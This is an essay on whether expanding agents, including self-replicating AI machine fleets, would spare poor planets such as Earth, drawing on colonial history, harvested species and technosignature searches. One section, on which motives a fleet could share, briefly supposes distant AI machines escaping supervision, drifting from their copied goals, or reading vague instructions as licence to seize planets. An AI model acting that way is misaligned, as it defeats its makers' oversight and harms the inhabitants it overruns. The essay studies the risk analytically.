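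A ship with the mass of a kilometre-sized asteroid would need roughly a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output to keep accelerating at about the strength of Earth's gravity. It would reach full speed after about 10 years by its own clocks, or about 10,000 years by clocks on Earth. By the same formula, all the energy humanity now uses could accelerate a ship of only about 7 tonnes, and would be needed for the full 10,000 years. Reiss and Feng imagine machines at stars along the route beaming power to the ships. People fleeing an expanding agent would have to keep those machines running in places the agent could reach, so this method would be hardest to use for the civilisations that most need to escape.

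Once at full speed, the ship would be hard to catch but easy to destroy if the agent knew its route. A collision with even a stationary one-gram grain would have the energy of about 200 million tonnes of TNT. The ship could turn only very slowly, moving less than 50,000 kilometres to one side in a year of Galaxy time.

Suppose the agent sets a trap on the planned route, and the ship begins to swerve a year before reaching it. The agent would need about a trillion one-gram grains to cover everywhere a ship 100 metres wide could be. The grains would weigh a million tonnes in total, about as much as an asteroid 90 metres across. If the ship began to swerve ten years before reaching the trap, the agent would need 10,000 times as many grains. An unpredictable route is therefore the ship's best defence, as Reiss and Feng also conclude. Watching for the ship would not help the agent, because light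 that left the ship a year before its arrival would reach the trap only 0.15 seconds before the ship did.

This lack of warning would also make the ship frightening. With the mass of a kilometre-sized asteroid, it would carry about 40 times the energy needed to take Earth apart. Its passengers would also have reason to be afraid, because a civilisation ahead of them could go from hunting and gathering to launching spacecraft in about one year of ship time. Reiss and Feng think the passengers of such ships would have strong reasons to hide, or to send probes to destroy possible enemies first. An agent that saw such a ship leaving could not be sure whether it carried refugees or was a weapon, and would have the best chance of destroying it early, while it was still slow enough to track.

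## What empires and harvested species show about poor targets

In the models of predators, fishing fleets and empires, an expander stops when exploiting the next target would take more than it returns. Real empires and hunters sometimes stopped there, but at other times they went further, for reasons an expanding agent might or might not share.

### Peoples that Rome turned away

Julius Caesar crossed to Britain twice, in 55 and 54 BC, and came back with hostages and slaves, but left no garrison. Strabo, in his *Geography*, explained a few decades later why Rome had not returned. British chieftains already courted the emperor and paid heavy duties on their trade with Gaul. To collect tribute as well, Rome would need at least one legion (about 5,000 men) and some cavalry, and the army's expenses would cancel out the tribute. Rome would also have to lower the duties, and would run some risk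 if it used force.

In the rule for expanding agents, the tribute is R and the cost of the army is C. These cancel out, so the decision depends on K, the duties Rome received from Britain while leaving it alone. But Strabo lived under the emperors who had chosen not to invade, so he may have been defending their policy.

Appian gives better evidence of restraint in the preface to his *Roman History*. He wrote in the second century that the emperors would rather look after what they had than rule "poverty-stricken and profitless tribes of barbarians". He had seen ambassadors from some of these tribes come to Rome and offer to become its subjects. The emperor refused them because they would be of no use, even though Rome would only have had to govern and defend them, not fight them.

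In the same passage, Appian says Rome spent more on some of its existing subjects than it received from them, because it thought giving them up would be dishonourable. The stopping rule seems to have had more influence on which peoples Rome accepted than on which ones it kept.

Being a poor target did not protect Britain either. The emperor Claudius invaded in AD 43 with about four legions. According to the biographer Suetonius, Claudius wanted a proper triumph and thought Britain was the best place to earn one. Suetonius adds that Nero later considered withdrawing, but stayed to avoid belittling Claudius's achievement. Rome kept three or four legions in the province for more than a century, so Strabo had probably underestimated the cost of holding it.

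Distance protected the far north for another forty years. IntraText has a translation of a speech that the historian Tacitus wrote for a northern leader facing the Roman army. The leader tells his men that remoteness has defended them until now, and that people always imagine the unknown to be marvellous. An attacker that has never seen a poor target may therefore overestimate R. The leader also says that the Romans rob rich enemies and want to dominate poor ones. Tacitus was writing literature, but the invasion of AD 43 fits this description of the Romans.

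Rome won that battle and gave up most of the north within a few years, when it needed troops on the Danube. It never invaded Ireland in all the time it ruled Britain, although Tacitus reports that his father-in-law, the general Agricola, thought one legion and a few auxiliaries could take and hold it.

### Which countries Europeans colonised

A few Roman examples could support almost any view. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) covers 111 countries, which contain about 95 per cent of the population outside Europe. Western European powers colonised 92 of them between 1463 and 1937.

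Ertan and his co-authors measured how developed each society was before Europeans arrived, using how long ago its people took up farming, its history of statehood and its technology in 1500. They also recorded its distance from Europe by sea and by land, its latitude and how well its climate suits malaria. Together, these factors explain over half of the variation in whether Europeans colonised a country and almost half in when they did so.

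Europeans were more likely to colonise the less developed societies, and did so sooner. If having little kept a people safe, we would expect the opposite. Ertan and his co-authors attribute this pattern to the more developed societies' ability to defend themselves. Europeans could not easily dominate the Ottoman or Ming empires in 1500, but the Incas and Aztecs had no steel weapons. In the published version, *Who was colonized and when?* (2016), Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman report the same pattern with other measures of development and disease. The effects of distance, disease and latitude depended more on which countries they included.

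However, a society's development in 1500 is a poor guide to what its land contained. The foragers of the North American plains owned little that a raider could carry away but lived on some of the best farmland in the world. The study is therefore strong evidence that weakness made conquest more likely, but much weaker evidence about the effect of poverty. An expanding agent might similarly want a planet's rock and sunlight whether or not the inhabitants had built anything with them.

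The results also show that being hard to reach protected some countries. In the 2012 version, a given distance over land discouraged colonisation 11 to 16 times as much as the same distance by sea. Afghanistan, Mongolia and Nepal, all landlocked, are among the 19 countries that Western Europeans never colonised. Malaria delayed colonisation but had no clear effect on whether it eventually happened. Europeans had traded on African coasts for centuries before they took most of the interior, so in the foraging model's terms, the people there were neglected only temporarily.

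### Wealth that is hard to collect

Even a productive society may yield little to an outsider. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that this explains where states arose. Farmers harvest cereals at one time of year and have to store them, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry the grain away. Cassava, a root crop, can stay in the ground until it is needed, and it rots soon after harvest. A village that grows cassava may be as well fed as one that grows wheat, but a distant ruler can take far less from it.

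They tested this on 1,248 societies that ethnographers had described, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They ranked each society on a five-level scale, from villages with no higher authority to large states. Since states might also encourage people to grow cereals, they used soil and climate data to predict which crop would yield more in each place. Growing cereals as the main crop raised a society by more than one level on that scale, while the productivity of its land had no significant effect.

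They found a similar pattern when crops from the Americas spread to the rest of the world after 1492 and changed which crops grew best in each region. Their direct evidence on taxes is more limited, covering only 56 societies. They also accept that cereals might have encouraged states in other ways, for example by requiring shared granaries or making trade easier. But if they are right, R should measure what the agent can collect, which may be far less than what the target has.

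The political scientist James Scott argued that some people deliberately made use of this. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), he writes that many people in the highlands of Southeast Asia, a region of about 2.5 million square kilometres, were descended from those who had fled the taxes, conscription and slavery of the rice-growing states in the valleys. They lived in small, scattered groups, moved often and grew root crops that ripened at different times, hidden underground. A valley king could send an army into the hills, but it would find little to eat and few people to capture.

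Scott says his account no longer applies after about 1950, because roads, aircraft and other "distance-demolishing technologies" let modern states reach the hills. These states also wanted the highlands' timber, minerals and borderland, which people there couldn't hide by changing how they farmed. A planet's inhabitants would face the same problem with an agent that wanted their rock and sunlight, because sunlight is more predictable than any harvest and rock doesn't spoil. They might do better against an agent that wanted their labour or knowledge, because it would have to find them and make them cooperate.

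### Claiming land before knowing its value

European powers controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914. They knew little about much of what they claimed. In 1890 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, joked that the Saharan land he had just conceded to France was what a farmer would call very light soil. Lord Rosebery, the foreign secretary in 1893, said Britain was "pegging out claims for the future".

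Rivalry can make such claims reasonable. Suppose claiming a territory costs 1, and one territory in 50 will turn out to be worth 100 while the rest are worth nothing. A power with no rivals should explore first and claim only the good ones, which gives it an average gain of 1.98 per territory, compared with 1 if it claims everything immediately. But if a rival will take whatever it leaves, waiting gains nothing, so it should claim everything, even though it will then own 49 worthless territories for each valuable one.

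In foraging theory, the forager knows what an item is worth as soon as it finds it. An agent with rivals might not have time to check, and so might claim a poor system. But claiming a system is different from exploiting the people who live there. European governments barely administered parts of their new colonies for years, and an agent that only wanted to keep others out could leave an inhabited planet alone.

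Some conquests happened without any government's approval. In December 1893 a French naval lieutenant named Boiteux took boats down the Niger and entered Timbuktu against orders. The colonel who went after him died with many of his men when Tuareg fighters attacked their camp. Instead of withdrawing, France kept a city that its government had not asked anyone to capture.

### How little France spent on West Africa

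Once France had taken its poor West African colonies, holding them cost French taxpayers little. *The Black Man's Burden* (Huillery 2014) uses colonial budgets to show that French West Africa took only 0.29 per cent of France's annual public spending, and that France supplied only about 2 per cent of the colony's public revenue. Africans paid nearly all the rest, including the salaries of French officials.

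Opalo, in *Africans Covered 98% of the Cost of Administering Colonial French West Africa*, also quotes Huillery's finding that conquest and "pacification" made up 80 per cent of what France spent on the colony from 1844 to 1957. Huillery also found that eight governors, their cabinets and about 120 district administrators took more than 13 per cent of local public spending.

France avoided the rising costs that stop an empire from expanding in Findlay's model, because the colony paid for its own occupation. Self-replicating machines would do much the same by building themselves from a target's rock. If conquest had cost France a hundredth as much, its total spending on the colony would have fallen by about four-fifths.

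France's return is harder to measure. In the passage Opalo quotes, Huillery calculates that colonisation was profitable if it added more than 3.2 billion francs, at 1914 values, to France's total production over the period. Her budgets can't show whether it did. *Measuring extractive institutions* finds that African producers in the French colonies received only a small fraction of the prices a competitive market would have paid. Traders could evidently take a good deal from people who had little, although this doesn't show that France as a whole made a profit.

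In the working paper *Colonialism on the Cheap*, Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues (2024) extend Huillery's method to nearly all of the empire that France built after 1830. They estimate that public spending on the empire averaged 1.3 per cent of France's GDP between 1833 and 1962, with 82 per cent going to the military. Spending as a share of GDP changed greatly near the end of that period.

| Period | Spending on the empire (share of French GDP) |
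|---|---|
| 1833–1869 | 0.4% |
| 1870–1919 | 0.5% |
| 1920–1939 | 0.6% |
| 1946–1962 | 3.2% |

The last figure is high mostly because of the wars of independence in Indochina and Algeria. Resistance made the empire about five times as expensive as it had been between the world wars, and France eventually left. This supports the stopping rule, but it also shows how slowly an expander may follow it. France fought in Indochina for about eight years and then in Algeria for nearly eight more. People who rely on making themselves too expensive to hold may have to survive for a long time after they have succeeded, because the occupier refuses to accept it.

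### Which of these motives a fleet could share

Claudius was a new emperor with no military reputation, and a triumph through the streets of Rome gave him one. A fleet of machines has no public to impress or throne to secure, so it would be strange for it to want this kind of prestige unless its makers had wanted it. But a reputation can also be useful. An agent that gave up a planet under pressure might encourage others to resist, so it could hold on to a worthless target for practical reasons that resemble Roman honour.

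Rivalry carries over to expanding agents more easily, because it requires only that someone else might take what the agent leaves, not vanity or any other human trait. The scramble for Africa involved several powers expanding at once, so it is a better guide to a region with several expanding agents than to one with a single agent. An agent without rivals could take its time finding out what each system was worth.

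The French officers in West Africa wanted promotion and fame, and their government was too far away to stop them. Machines at different stars would be even harder to supervise, since an order would take years to arrive. However, if the machines had copied their goals accurately, none would want promotion or fame, and each would do what the others would do in its place. The danger would come from copies whose goals had changed, or from instructions vague enough to let a machine treat taking a planet as part of its job.

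Rivalry is therefore the motive on this list that an AI fleet is most likely to share. Without the other motives, some of history's worst exceptions to the stopping rule would disappear, but an agent that follows the rule perfectly will still take every poor target that yields more than the resources needed to take it.

### Stocks that recovered after the hunters left

Hunters cared less about honour than emperors did, so they should be more likely to leave poor targets alone. For example, hunters on the Pacific coast of North America killed northern elephant seals for their oil until, by the 1880s, too few were left to justify a voyage. A small group survived on Guadalupe Island, off Mexico, and their descendants now number around 200,000.

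James Weddell, a sealing captain, estimated in the 1820s that hunters had already taken about 1.2 million fur seal skins from South Georgia, an island near Antarctica. The hunters left once seals became scarce, but they returned in the 1870s, when numbers had partly recovered, and again in the early twentieth century. A few seals survived these later hunts too, and with legal protection the population grew into the millions.

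Both species recovered because, once the ships had gone, they could breed faster than people killed them. But at South Georgia, the ships returned because the animals had recovered. A civilisation that rebuilt itself after an agent had lost interest could also attract the agent again, and it would have no law to protect it the next time.

### When rarity raises the price

Collectors nearly drove the elephant seals extinct after the animals' oil was no longer worth a voyage. In 1892 an expedition for the Smithsonian Institution found eight of them on Guadalupe Island and killed seven for museums. The seals' rarity made them worth the voyage, because the collectors thought the species was about to disappear and wanted specimens while they could still get them.

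The Gordon–Schaefer model assumes that a fish sells for the same price however few remain. *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* (Franck Courchamp and colleagues, 2006) presents a model in which the price rises as a species becomes rarer, as it does for some trophies, exotic pets and luxury foods. If the price rises faster than the cost of finding the next animal, hunting remains profitable until none are left.

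In the earlier fishing example, one unit of effort catches 1 per cent of the stock and costs 2, and a fish sells for 10 when there are 100 in the sea. The point at which fishing stops depends on how the price changes each time the stock halves.

| Price each time the stock halves | Stock at which fishing stops paying |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 20 |
| Rises by 41% | 4 |
| Doubles | Never |

In the bottom row, a boat catches half as many fish when the stock halves but sells each one for twice as much, so it always earns 10 for an outlay of 2. If the price rises faster than that, scarcity can make a species worth hunting when it wasn't before. For example, if effort costs 20 and the price quadruples each time the stock halves, fishing loses money at 100 fish but makes a profit once something else has reduced the stock to fewer than 50.

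The Chinese bahaba is a large fish that people in southern China prize for its swim bladder. By the 1990s fishermen were catching only a few each year, but they kept looking because a single bladder could be worth more than its weight in gold.

An agent that wants matter and energy has no reason to value a rare planet more than a common one, since a tonne of iron is equally useful wherever it comes from. Rarity would matter to an agent that collects information. It might value humanity far more if it had found no other civilisation than if it had found a thousand. Whether this protected people would depend on what the agent wanted to keep. Rarity would raise K if the agent wanted a living civilisation, but it would raise R if the agent wanted specimens or recordings, as it did for the museum collectors.

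### Taken on the way to something else

Hunters can also wipe out a rare species while hunting a more common one. Trevor Branch, Aaron Lobo and Steven Purcell (2013), in *Opportunistic Exploitation*, describe how this happens where people hunt several species together. Hunters take the most valuable species first, until it is too scarce to support a hunt of its own. They then turn to something more common, but still take any of the rare animals they meet. The common species pays for the trip, so a rare animal only has to be worth the small extra effort of catching it.

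Suppose the fishing boats that would have stopped at a stock of 20 can also catch a cheaper fish, which sells for 5 and always has a stock of 60. One unit of effort now brings in 3 from the cheaper fish alone, which more than covers the cost of 2. The boats therefore keep fishing however rare the valuable fish becomes, so scarcity no longer protects it.

Antarctic whalers preferred blue whales, the largest species, but turned to fin whales and then sei whales as blue whales became scarce. They still killed the blue whales they came across. Scientists estimate that the Antarctic blue whale population fell from about 239,000 before whaling to a few hundred in the early 1970s, less than 0.2 per cent of its original size.

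The inhabited planet in the opening example is in much the same position, since the star and the asteroids make the fleet's journey worthwhile. But a poor planet is worth less than the rest of its system, whereas whalers wanted a blue whale more than a fin whale. This difference helps the planet, because the fleet might pass it by if its material weren't worth the time needed to dismantle it.

An animal that nobody wants may do even worse if it lives among highly valuable ones. The vaquita, a small porpoise found only in the northern Gulf of California, has no commercial value. But vaquitas drown in illegal nets that fishermen set for the totoaba, a large fish whose valuable swim bladder became popular as a substitute for the bahaba's. A 1997 survey put the number of vaquitas at 567, and only about ten now remain.

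### Cheap copies and stable aims

All these expanders ran short of something that self-replicating machines could make. Rome had a fixed number of legions and moved them to the Danube when it needed them there. The sealers had to feed their crews and sell enough skins to pay for the ship, so they went home when the seals ran out. Machines that built copies of themselves from local material could stay in a system indefinitely, leaving a target no time to recover. These cases may therefore make poor targets look safer from such machines than they are.

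French West Africa and the whales caught during hunts for other species are better guides, because in both cases somebody else paid most of the cost. Poverty and scarcity gave little protection in these cases.

Human aims also change in a way that an expanding agent's might not. Augustus left Britain alone and Claudius invaded it, though the island had not become much richer in between. If each new ruler has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to conquer a poor neighbour for personal reasons, the chance that at least one of 20 rulers will want to is about 64 per cent. If an agent never changed its aims and had decided that a planet was not worth taking, it would reconsider only when the resources it would spend or gain by taking the planet changed.

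But changing aims have also saved species. Public attitudes to whales changed so much in the twentieth century that most whaling countries agreed to stop commercial hunting from the 1980s, even where it was still profitable. In terms of the rule for expanding agents, K rose from almost nothing to more than the whales were worth as oil and meat. An agent with stable aims that initially placed no value on a civilisation would never come to value it.

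## What the untouched Solar System shows

Earth is itself a poor target, and nobody has taken it. If expanding agents have passed this way, its survival is direct evidence of how they treat such planets, unlike records of emperors or whalers, but Earth would look the same if none had ever come.

### The argument from Hart and Tipler

Hart and Tipler's arguments rely on civilisations having had far more time than they need to cross the Galaxy. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of light speed could have crossed it 4,500 times since Earth formed. According to *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026), about 2 million old Sun-like stars have also passed within 100 light years of the Sun in the last 2 billion years, when Earth's oxygen would have shown a distant observer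 that the planet had life.

Either no expander reached the Solar System, or one came and left it untouched. Hart and Tipler chose the first explanation and concluded that humanity is alone. Vidal and colleagues object that nobody has searched well enough to rule out probes or past visits. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, relies on a narrower fact that is harder to dispute: whatever may lie undiscovered nearby, nobody has ever taken over Earth for their own purposes. If they had, we would not be here with our evolutionary history intact.

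### How much survival can prove

Suppose there are only two possibilities, that expanders always strip the systems they reach or that they always leave them alone, and that both seem equally likely at first. Let c be the chance that an expander has reached the Solar System. If expanders leave systems alone, an untouched Solar System is certain. If they strip systems, its chance is 1 − c. By Bayes' rule, the chance that expanders leave systems alone becomes:

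1 / (2 − c)

| Chance that an expander came (c), before looking | Chance that expanders leave systems alone, after looking | Chance that one came, after looking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 53% | 5% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 91% | 82% |

The untouched Solar System is strong evidence of restraint only for someone who was already nearly sure that an expander had come. Settlement models with lasting gaps and the possibility that civilisations are rare are both reasons to choose a lower c.

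Even in the bottom row, poverty explains little of the restraint. An agent that skipped Earth because it had too little to offer would still want the asteroids, the giant planets and the Sun's light, none of which is poor. Suppose expanders are equally likely to follow any of three policies: take everything, take everything except poor planets, or leave the whole system alone. If c is 50 per cent, finding the whole system untouched raises the probability of the third policy from a third to a half. The probability of the second falls from a third to a quarter, because under that policy the Sun would be untouched only if nobody came.

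The untouched Solar System is slight evidence against the idea that expanders take rich resources but leave poor planets alone. If anyone did come, they either wanted very little or had some reason to leave the rich resources alone too.

### Why observers find their planets intact

These calculations leave out the fact that nobody could observe a stripped Earth from its surface. This selection effect is central to the "grabby aliens" model, which Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson published in 2021. Grabby civilisations expand, visibly change the regions they hold and prevent new civilisations from arising there.

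The model has three parameters, and Hanson and his co-authors estimate each from something we can observe. One is the number of hard steps, unlikely events that must all happen before a civilisation can appear. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. They estimate n from the time Earth has left, which is only about a billion years of habitability. If a planet completes n hard steps within a window of length T, the average time left over is T/(n + 1). A window of 5.5 billion years with a billion left is therefore consistent with four or five steps.

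The second parameter sets how often grabby civilisations appear. Small stars can last for trillions of years, so if their planets can support life, most civilisations should arise far later than ours did. In the model, ours arose early because grabby civilisations will soon fill the available space and prevent later ones from arising.

The last parameter is the speed of expansion, which *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* infers from an empty sky. If a civilisation a billion light years away starts expanding at half the speed of light, its light arrives a billion years before its ships (ignoring the expansion of the universe). At 99 per cent of light speed, the warning lasts only about 10 million years. Few observers would live during such a short interval, so most would see no expanders. In a typical run described in Moore's (2022) review of the paper, expanders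 already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and we would meet one in about 200 million years.

Two hypothetical galaxies each have 1,000 planets where a civilisation would arise if left alone. Expanders reach 900 of these planets in each galaxy. In one they strip the 900, so only 100 civilisations appear, and in the other they spare them, so all 1,000 appear. Every civilisation in either galaxy finds its planet intact, so someone who considers only what a typical civilisation would see cannot tell which galaxy they are in.

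The answer changes under the Self-Indication Assumption, a disputed rule that gives more weight to possible worlds containing more observers in our situation. The restrained galaxy has ten times as many, so the rule favours it by ten to one and restores the 91 per cent in the table. How much we can learn about restraint from Earth's survival therefore depends on whether we accept this assumption, as well as on c.

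Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, apply this rule to a universe of expanders that leave no room for newcomers. They find that it divides the probability of any expansion speed v by v³. Someone who thought 10 and 90 per cent of light speed equally likely would then favour the slower one by 729 to 1, only because slow expanders leave more room for observers like us. Olson and Ord regard this as a prediction that future spacecraft could test. Success in building very fast probes would count against the rule.

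### Kipping's objections

The astronomer David Kipping made three criticisms of the grabby aliens model. Nobody knows whether the hard-steps model is true. If small red stars cannot support complex life, we don't need expanders to explain why humanity appeared early. And the model explains why we don't see expanders by claiming that they travel at nearly the speed of light, which no experiment could disprove. Kipping prefers to suppose that civilisations like ours almost never become aggressive expanders.

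Hanson answered in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*. He accepts that planets around small stars face more obstacles, but he is more optimistic about those covered in ocean. He says that once we saw expanders, we could confirm a fast speed as easily as a slow one, and that our own engineering will show much sooner how fast anyone can go. His main objection is that Kipping's chance of expansion would have to be extremely small. The observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars. If even one in a billion produced a civilisation like ours, there would be 10¹⁵ of them, and the chance of each becoming a visible expander would have to be less than about one in 10¹⁵ for us to expect none.

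Hanson finds it easier to believe that life rarely gets as far as we have. But the dispute matters less for how expanders would treat poor civilisations than for the history of the universe, because neither side thinks a grabby civilisation has reached Earth. Hardly anyone expands if Kipping is right, while expanders exist but haven't reached us if Hanson is. Either way, we can't tell from Earth's survival whether expanders would show restraint.

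### Expanders that let others live

Some expanders might not prevent new civilisations. The writer Magnus Vinding argues that a "quiet" expander could spread just as widely, leave its regions looking natural and let life evolve there, as long as no newcomer became powerful enough to rival it. It might do this to study young civilisations, to hide from enemies or to keep its own distant settlements from diverging. Ivliev draws a similar conclusion from the lack of artefacts.

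If quiet expanders exist, many observers could be living among them without knowing it. Suppose grabby expanders hold 40 per cent of habitable planets, quiet ones hold another 40 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent are unreached. Civilisations arise only in the quiet and unreached regions, so two-thirds of them live under a quiet expander. If quiet expanders held 1 per cent and grabby ones 79 per cent, the share would be about 5 per cent. The selection effect excludes observers from grabby regions, but we cannot infer from it how common quiet expanders are. Vinding offers the idea as a neglected possibility and does not claim that it is true.

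An older version is the zoo hypothesis, which the astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973. It holds that advanced civilisations avoid contact with Earth to let it develop naturally. Here too, one exception would break the rule. A civilisation that arose 100 million years before any other might be able to impose the rule on the rest, but it would have to enforce it for a very long time.

Crawford thinks the choice may come down to "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that technological civilisations have always been very rare. He leans towards rarity because of the problem of exceptions.

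In the rule for expanding agents, a zoo requires a high K because its keepers give up the Sun as well as Earth. A quiet expander hiding from enemies might instead spare Earth because conspicuous industry here would expose the expander and so raise C. Neither explanation requires Earth to be poor, and a planet that became rich would be just as safe until its inhabitants looked like rivals.

### Heat from other galaxies

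The selection effect applies only to the place where the observer lives. Humans could exist here and still see a distant galaxy that expanders had stripped, so the sky is a better place than Earth to look for evidence of them.

Suppose expanders are common enough that, on average, one would have reached any given place by now. By Olson and Ord's formulas, the chance that a place is still untouched is then about 37 per cent, whatever the expanders' speed. If expanders travel at half the speed of light, an observer in an untouched place should be able to see about seven expanding civilisations, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in 1,000. At 90 per cent of light speed, the chance of seeing none is about 69 per cent. A thorough search that found nothing would therefore be strong evidence against common, slow and visible expanders, but weak evidence against fast ones.

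Searches for civilisations that have spread across a galaxy look mainly for waste heat. A galaxy full of Dyson swarms should be dimmer than normal in visible light and brighter in the infrared. Dust has much the same effect, which limited earlier searches. A 2015 survey of about 100,000 objects could rule out only civilisations that used more than about 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's starlight.

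Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each of 129 nearby galaxies, using brightness measurements from the ultraviolet to the infrared. They tested their method by adding simulated swarms to the data. It could detect a civilisation using 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in a galaxy that forms few new stars, but in a dusty spiral like our own the civilisation would have to use about 20 per cent to be detected.

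Curtis and colleagues found no swarms in their sample of 129 galaxies. If 2.3 per cent of galaxies had swarms, a random sample of that size would include none about 5 per cent of the time. After allowing for swarms that their method would miss, they conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have a civilisation using a quarter of the starlight. In quiet galaxies without a dominant active black hole, the typical upper limit on the share of starlight used is below 0.3 per cent.

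These limits are evidence against expanders that use most of the energy within reach. They don't apply to small probes, or to swarms much colder than about −170 °C. A survey of this kind also couldn't show whether an expander had spared the poor planets in its territory. Earth receives such a small share of the Sun's light that a galaxy would look the same whether every such planet had kept its light or none had.

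### Heat from nearby stars

Searches within our Galaxy can look for a swarm around a single star. In 2024, a Swedish-led team called Project Hephaistos picked out seven candidates from about 5 million stars, all small red stars within about 1,000 light years. Each seemed to give off between 7 and 17 per cent of its energy as unexplained infrared.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined two of the seven with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases, the infrared came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind the star. An older, lower-resolution telescope had merged the two. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), also in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the candidates are otherwise ordinary stars and had no clear explanation for the other five. Background galaxies seem a likely explanation, since *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants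 of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that one type of dusty galaxy is common enough to account for all seven.

Even if all the remaining candidates were swarms, they would make up one in a million of the stars the team examined. But natural dust can hide a swarm that captures only a little of a star's light, so limits on small swarms are much weaker.

### Machines close to home

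A Dyson swarm around the Sun or a half-dismantled planet would be obvious. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) reports that probes have ruled out cities and other kilometre-sized structures on the surfaces of the Moon and Mars. Telescopes have found no reflective objects larger than about 1 to 10 metres at the Earth–Moon Lagrange points, where a probe could stay with little fuel.

Smaller things could easily have escaped notice. Vidal and colleagues list the finest detail that spacecraft have mapped on different bodies.

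| Body | Finest detail mapped |
|---|---|
| Moon | 0.5 m |
| Mars | 100 m (1 m for 1% of the surface) |
| Mercury | 250 m |
| Ceres, the best case among the main-belt asteroids | 410 m |
| Venus | 1 km |
| Moons of Uranus | About 10 km |

A 10-metre machine on Ceres would be far too small to show up on such a map. Even on the Moon, nobody has systematically searched all the detailed images. On Earth's surface, erosion and moving plates would probably have destroyed any artefact more than 4 million years old, which leaves more than 99.9 per cent of the planet's history unchecked. The lack of a known probe in Earth orbit is therefore weak evidence about the 2 million stars that came close.

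Several claimed finds are disputed. Beatriz Villarroel and colleagues noticed nine points of light on a photograph taken at Palomar Observatory in April 1950, before the first human satellite. The points were missing from an image made half an hour earlier. They suggested that reflective objects in orbit might explain such flashes, but Watters and colleagues challenged their main arguments in 2026, and others suspect flaws in the photographic plates. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) reviews the claim that the interstellar object 'Oumuamua was artificial, which other astronomers reject, and finds no strong evidence that any UFO report involved alien visitors. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes the search for nearby probes as the least explored approach in the field, largely because space missions are expensive.

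Dust might reveal even civilisations that hide or never come here. Any industry in space produces debris, and starlight can push the smallest specks into interstellar space. Crawford points out that the keepers of a zoo might be unable to stop such specks from drifting into the Solar System. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) proposes looking for them in a cubic metre of lunar soil. Finding some would raise c by showing that others had built things in space, but it would not show that anyone had visited Earth and spared it.

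An ancient mine on an asteroid would be much better evidence. It would show that somebody had taken richer material nearby and left Earth intact, as the argument about poor targets predicts. Nobody has looked closely enough to rule one out. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* predicts that any such discovery will be a by-product of humanity's own mining, much as geologists looking for oil found the Chicxulub crater decades before anyone understood its importance.
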